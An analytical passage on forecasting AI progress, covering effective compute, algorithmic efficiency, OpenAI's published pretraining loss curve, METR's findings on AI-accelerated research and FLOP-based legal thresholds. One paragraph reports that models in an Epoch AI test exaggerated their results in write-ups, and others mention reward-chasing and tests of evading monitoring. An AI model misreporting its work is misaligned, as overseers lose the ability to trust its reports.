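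Progress in 3D reconstruction slowed in this way after Instant-NGP, and later refinements to the Transformer were modest. But in the equation, all improvements come from one stock of ideas, whereas a new approach can allow improvements that made no sense before, as splatting did when it dropped the neural network. Forecasters should probably expect some slowing after a large jump, but they shouldn't assume that the slowing cancels the gain.

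### If the growth of compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues modeled what would happen if developers could no longer increase compute so quickly. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI agent can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled every seven months.

In the model, A eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If spending on experiments and training grows more slowly, a developer's training runs grow more slowly and its methods also improve more slowly. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

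In the example above, halving both growth rates on a logarithmic scale lowers them from 4.1x to 2.0x and from 3x to 1.7x. Effective compute then grows 3.5x a year instead of 12.3x, and a thousandfold jump saves 5.5 years instead of 2.8.

OpenAI projects that its compute will grow at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. Under those projections, Whitfill and colleagues expect agents to reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because agents reach that level later and more of the progress toward it happens after compute growth slows.

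The evidence for the model is thin. It predicts that, with methods held fixed, the time horizon rises as a power of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after a correction for models whose size and training text were out of balance. The horizon levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The model also assumes that research is limited by compute for experiments, not by labour, which rules out the possibility that AI researchers could keep progress going when compute stops growing.

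### Gains that depend on the size of the run

The forecast formula needs a single number for the yearly gain from methods, but the yearly gain from a scale-dependent improvement varies with how fast compute grows. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, rises by 59% a year when training compute grows 4.1x a year. If compute growth slows to 2x a year, the advantage rises by 26%, and if growth stops, it doesn't rise at all. Measured progress can therefore fall even if researchers are as productive as before, and a forecaster who applies the yearly gain from a period of fast compute growth to a slower period will overestimate the gain.

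*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of Gundlach and colleagues as gains of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier. Over ten years, these rates compound to 58x and 9,500x. Both rates can be right, so a forecaster has to choose the one that fits the size of the run being forecast.

Some better methods may also need a lot of compute before they outperform existing ones. For example, a method whose compute-equivalent gain at C FLOP is (C/10^24)^0.2 would be a quarter as efficient as the old method in a test run of 10^21 FLOP, equally efficient at 10^24, and four times as efficient at 10^27. A laboratory that tests ideas in small runs would reject this one. Even if a laboratory kept it, the gain would reach 1000x only at 10^39 FLOP.

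Gains can also shrink as models grow. Careful selection of training text seems to help small models more than large ones, so a large gain in a small experiment can shrink in a large training run. Before adding a thousandfold gain to a trend, a forecaster should first check the scale at which it was measured.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Until late 2026, outsiders had to infer the progress of the leading companies from benchmark scores and guesses about compute. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rises from 37% to 47%.

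In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 published models, which OpenAI had measured on text from its own codebase that the models had not trained on. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The factor depends on the fit, and METR's range is roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's analyses.

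A forecaster can't tell from a steeper curve how much effective compute grew, because that depends on the irreducible loss. Mint's *Explained* notes that Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the weaknesses of the measure. The floor has a large effect on the estimate. Suppose that the loss above the floor shrinks as C^(−0.093), the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues found for a modern Transformer, and that the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.76.

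| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6x |
| 0.5 | 100x |
| 0.6 | 860x |

The same published curve is compatible with a modest improvement and with almost a thousandfold one. (The exponent comes from small models and ordinary text, so it may not fit large models and code.)

### Why the loss fell faster

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that, in a footnote to Pachocki's post, OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. OpenAI also says there that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

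gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tells a similar story in more detail. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem in a model with the internal name Spud, around March 2026, which is where the curve bends. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as the result of two years of research. The company could apply all those improvements at once and then move quickly to larger runs, because it had acquired the chips in the meantime. gw considers this the explanation that others have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

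If gw is right, the change of slope exaggerates the acceleration, because the first line is too flat and the second too steep. The loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, an average of about 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the early slope.

Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which changes the loss per token, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. But a change in tokens in 2024 can't explain a bend in 2026, and Microsoft, which uses the same tokens, has since reported a similar result on the same data, with OpenAI's permission. Its MAI-2 Base reached 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

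Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, according to Techkoll's account of an update by METR. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat, which fits gw's story. The two companies use different test data, so their loss levels aren't comparable.

### What loss leaves out

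The broad capability indexes show no bend in early 2026, which is hard to explain if the loss curve measures ability. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. According to Techkoll's summary, they argue that models differ in how well they use a long answer as well as in how well they predict the next token. The indexes let models write as much as they need, so better use of long answers can raise the scores while the loss hardly moves. They add that OpenAI's models have relied on the two abilities in different proportions over time.

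In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan argues that loss measures only pretraining. He says large-scale reinforcement learning has made models far more capable while barely changing loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists his examples from OpenAI in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The scores in these examples are on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

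| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A forecaster who watched only the loss would have seen almost no progress from GPT-4o to o3, although the score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but ranked third in ability. Three generations of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

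Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and IT之家 reports that many took far less. Kaplan concludes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in ability in recent years. Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and at 4.1x growth a year, a run of that size would reach nearly 7 × 10^26 FLOP by 2026. Anyone who assumed that Anthropic's runs had grown at this rate will have overestimated its physical compute and underestimated how much its methods contributed.

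Compute still matters despite large efficiency gains, and Kaplan ranks it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. A small final run can therefore depend on a great deal of earlier compute that its FLOP count doesn't include.

### AI research as a source of new gains

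METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the strongest evidence that AI now produces efficiency gains itself. It found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and attributed most of the speedup to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives the interval around that estimate as roughly 1.3x to 3x.

If ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho and colleagues assumed for their merged benchmarks, then doubling the pace of improvement squares the yearly growth in effective compute, from 12.3x to 151x. Since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the gain from methods must have risen from 3x to 37x a year, with METR's interval giving a range of 6x to 450x. At 37x a year, a thousandfold gain would be less than two years of normal progress. This calculation assumes that index scores measure ability accurately.

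People disagree about how much of the acceleration AI caused. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks Anthropic's public record partly shows a company catching up with its competitors. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but leave open how much came from AI. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted METR's points as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. This fits the data quite well and leaves less of the acceleration to attribute to AI. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring as a major cause. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

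Better methods make models more capable, and more capable models help find better methods. Cunningham and colleagues calculate what this loop would need to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Each extra point on Epoch AI's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the gain at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The loop is about three-fifths as strong as it needs to be, so it already speeds up research, but the effect would fade if companies stopped adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough, and the 9% seems to be rising.

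Even above the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. If training consists of two processes that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, a thousandfold gain in that process cuts the total to 50.05%, making training only about twice as efficient. Gains from keeping chips busier also stop at full utilisation, however good AI is at writing fast programs. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result with little compute, as with faster code, and least with designing new kinds of network. Such new designs produced most of the Transformer's gain.

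Epoch AI tested this weak spot directly in October 2026 by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. The agents in the nanoGPT speedrun also struggled to find new methods.

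Pachocki expects a sudden change in pretraining research, possibly as soon as 2027. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki thinks pretraining research could see a similar surge because people have often overlooked simple ideas for years, as with the repeated sums in clustering programs. But a training method whose gain depends on scale may show its value only in an expensive run, whereas a mathematician can check a proof at a desk.

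Forecasts based on index scores can also overstate how much useful work models can do. Naam compares Google's and OpenAI's own records with forecasts that convert index scores into the length of task a model can handle. At 80% reliability, models complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools). The forecast lengths are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Even an accurate forecast of effective compute can therefore be wrong about when AI will do a researcher's job.

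### Legal thresholds in FLOP

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26.

By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below California's compute threshold, provided that the company counts all the compute the law counts. The law still covers a large developer that has trained at least one model above the threshold, but some of its duties apply only to models above it. Similarly, Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold, while gpt-oss-20b, which scores about as well on MMLU, was trained with a thirtieth of the threshold amount.

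Models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable as methods improve, while growth in compute pushes models further behind the best ones above it. If efficiency improves 3x a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in 2.1 years. At 37x a year, that drop would take less than eight months. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP therefore offsets the efficiency gains of only that period.

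A thousandfold gain would upset forecasts based on compute far more than a smaller one. At 40% utilisation and $3 an hour for each H100, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $210 million and occupies 29,000 chips for 100 days. With a method a thousand times as efficient, 29 chips could do the same job in the same time for $210,000. If an international agreement covered only clusters of more than 1,000 chips, inspectors would detect the first run but not the second. To detect both, they would have to monitor clusters small enough for a university department to own.

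### The case for still counting compute

Compute is still worth keeping as a measure because a developer knows how much it plans to use before training starts, while loss and test scores can be measured only once the model exists. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count.

A jump in efficiency also helps the owners of large clusters. If a new method lets 29 chips match today's best model, 29,000 chips can train something much better, so the most capable models would probably still come from the largest runs. This is even more likely if the gain grows with scale. When it grows as C^0.2, a run with a thousandth of the compute gets only a quarter of the gain. This supports a rule aimed at the most capable models of the day, but not one aimed at a fixed danger, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon, because small runs will sooner or later reach that level.

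Monitoring clusters also covers the experiments that lead to new methods. If nine-tenths of research compute goes into experiments, a rule based only on the FLOP of the final run misses most of what produces the gains. A limit on clusters would slow those experiments too. Under Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that experiments are the bottleneck, it would slow the improvement of methods in proportion, but it would slow improvement much less if AI researchers can make progress with very little compute.

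Pachocki proposes limits based partly on loss. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This has an advantage over counting FLOP, because a more efficient method lowers the loss and so brings a developer closer to the limit. The METR researcher who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, prefers this to limits based on compute alone for the same reason (quoted by thezvi).

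But a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan warns that developers could manipulate the measure, and that the limit could push them towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase the score. Losses are also hard to compare between companies, which use different tokens and test data. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring loss per byte of text, which would remove the difference in tokens.

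Kaplan would rather combine several checks. According to IT之家, these include capability tests on the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and resident outside auditors. Developers would also wait for a period before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. None of these checks depends on a FLOP count, so a sudden efficiency gain would not make them obsolete, but most can begin only after the model is trained.
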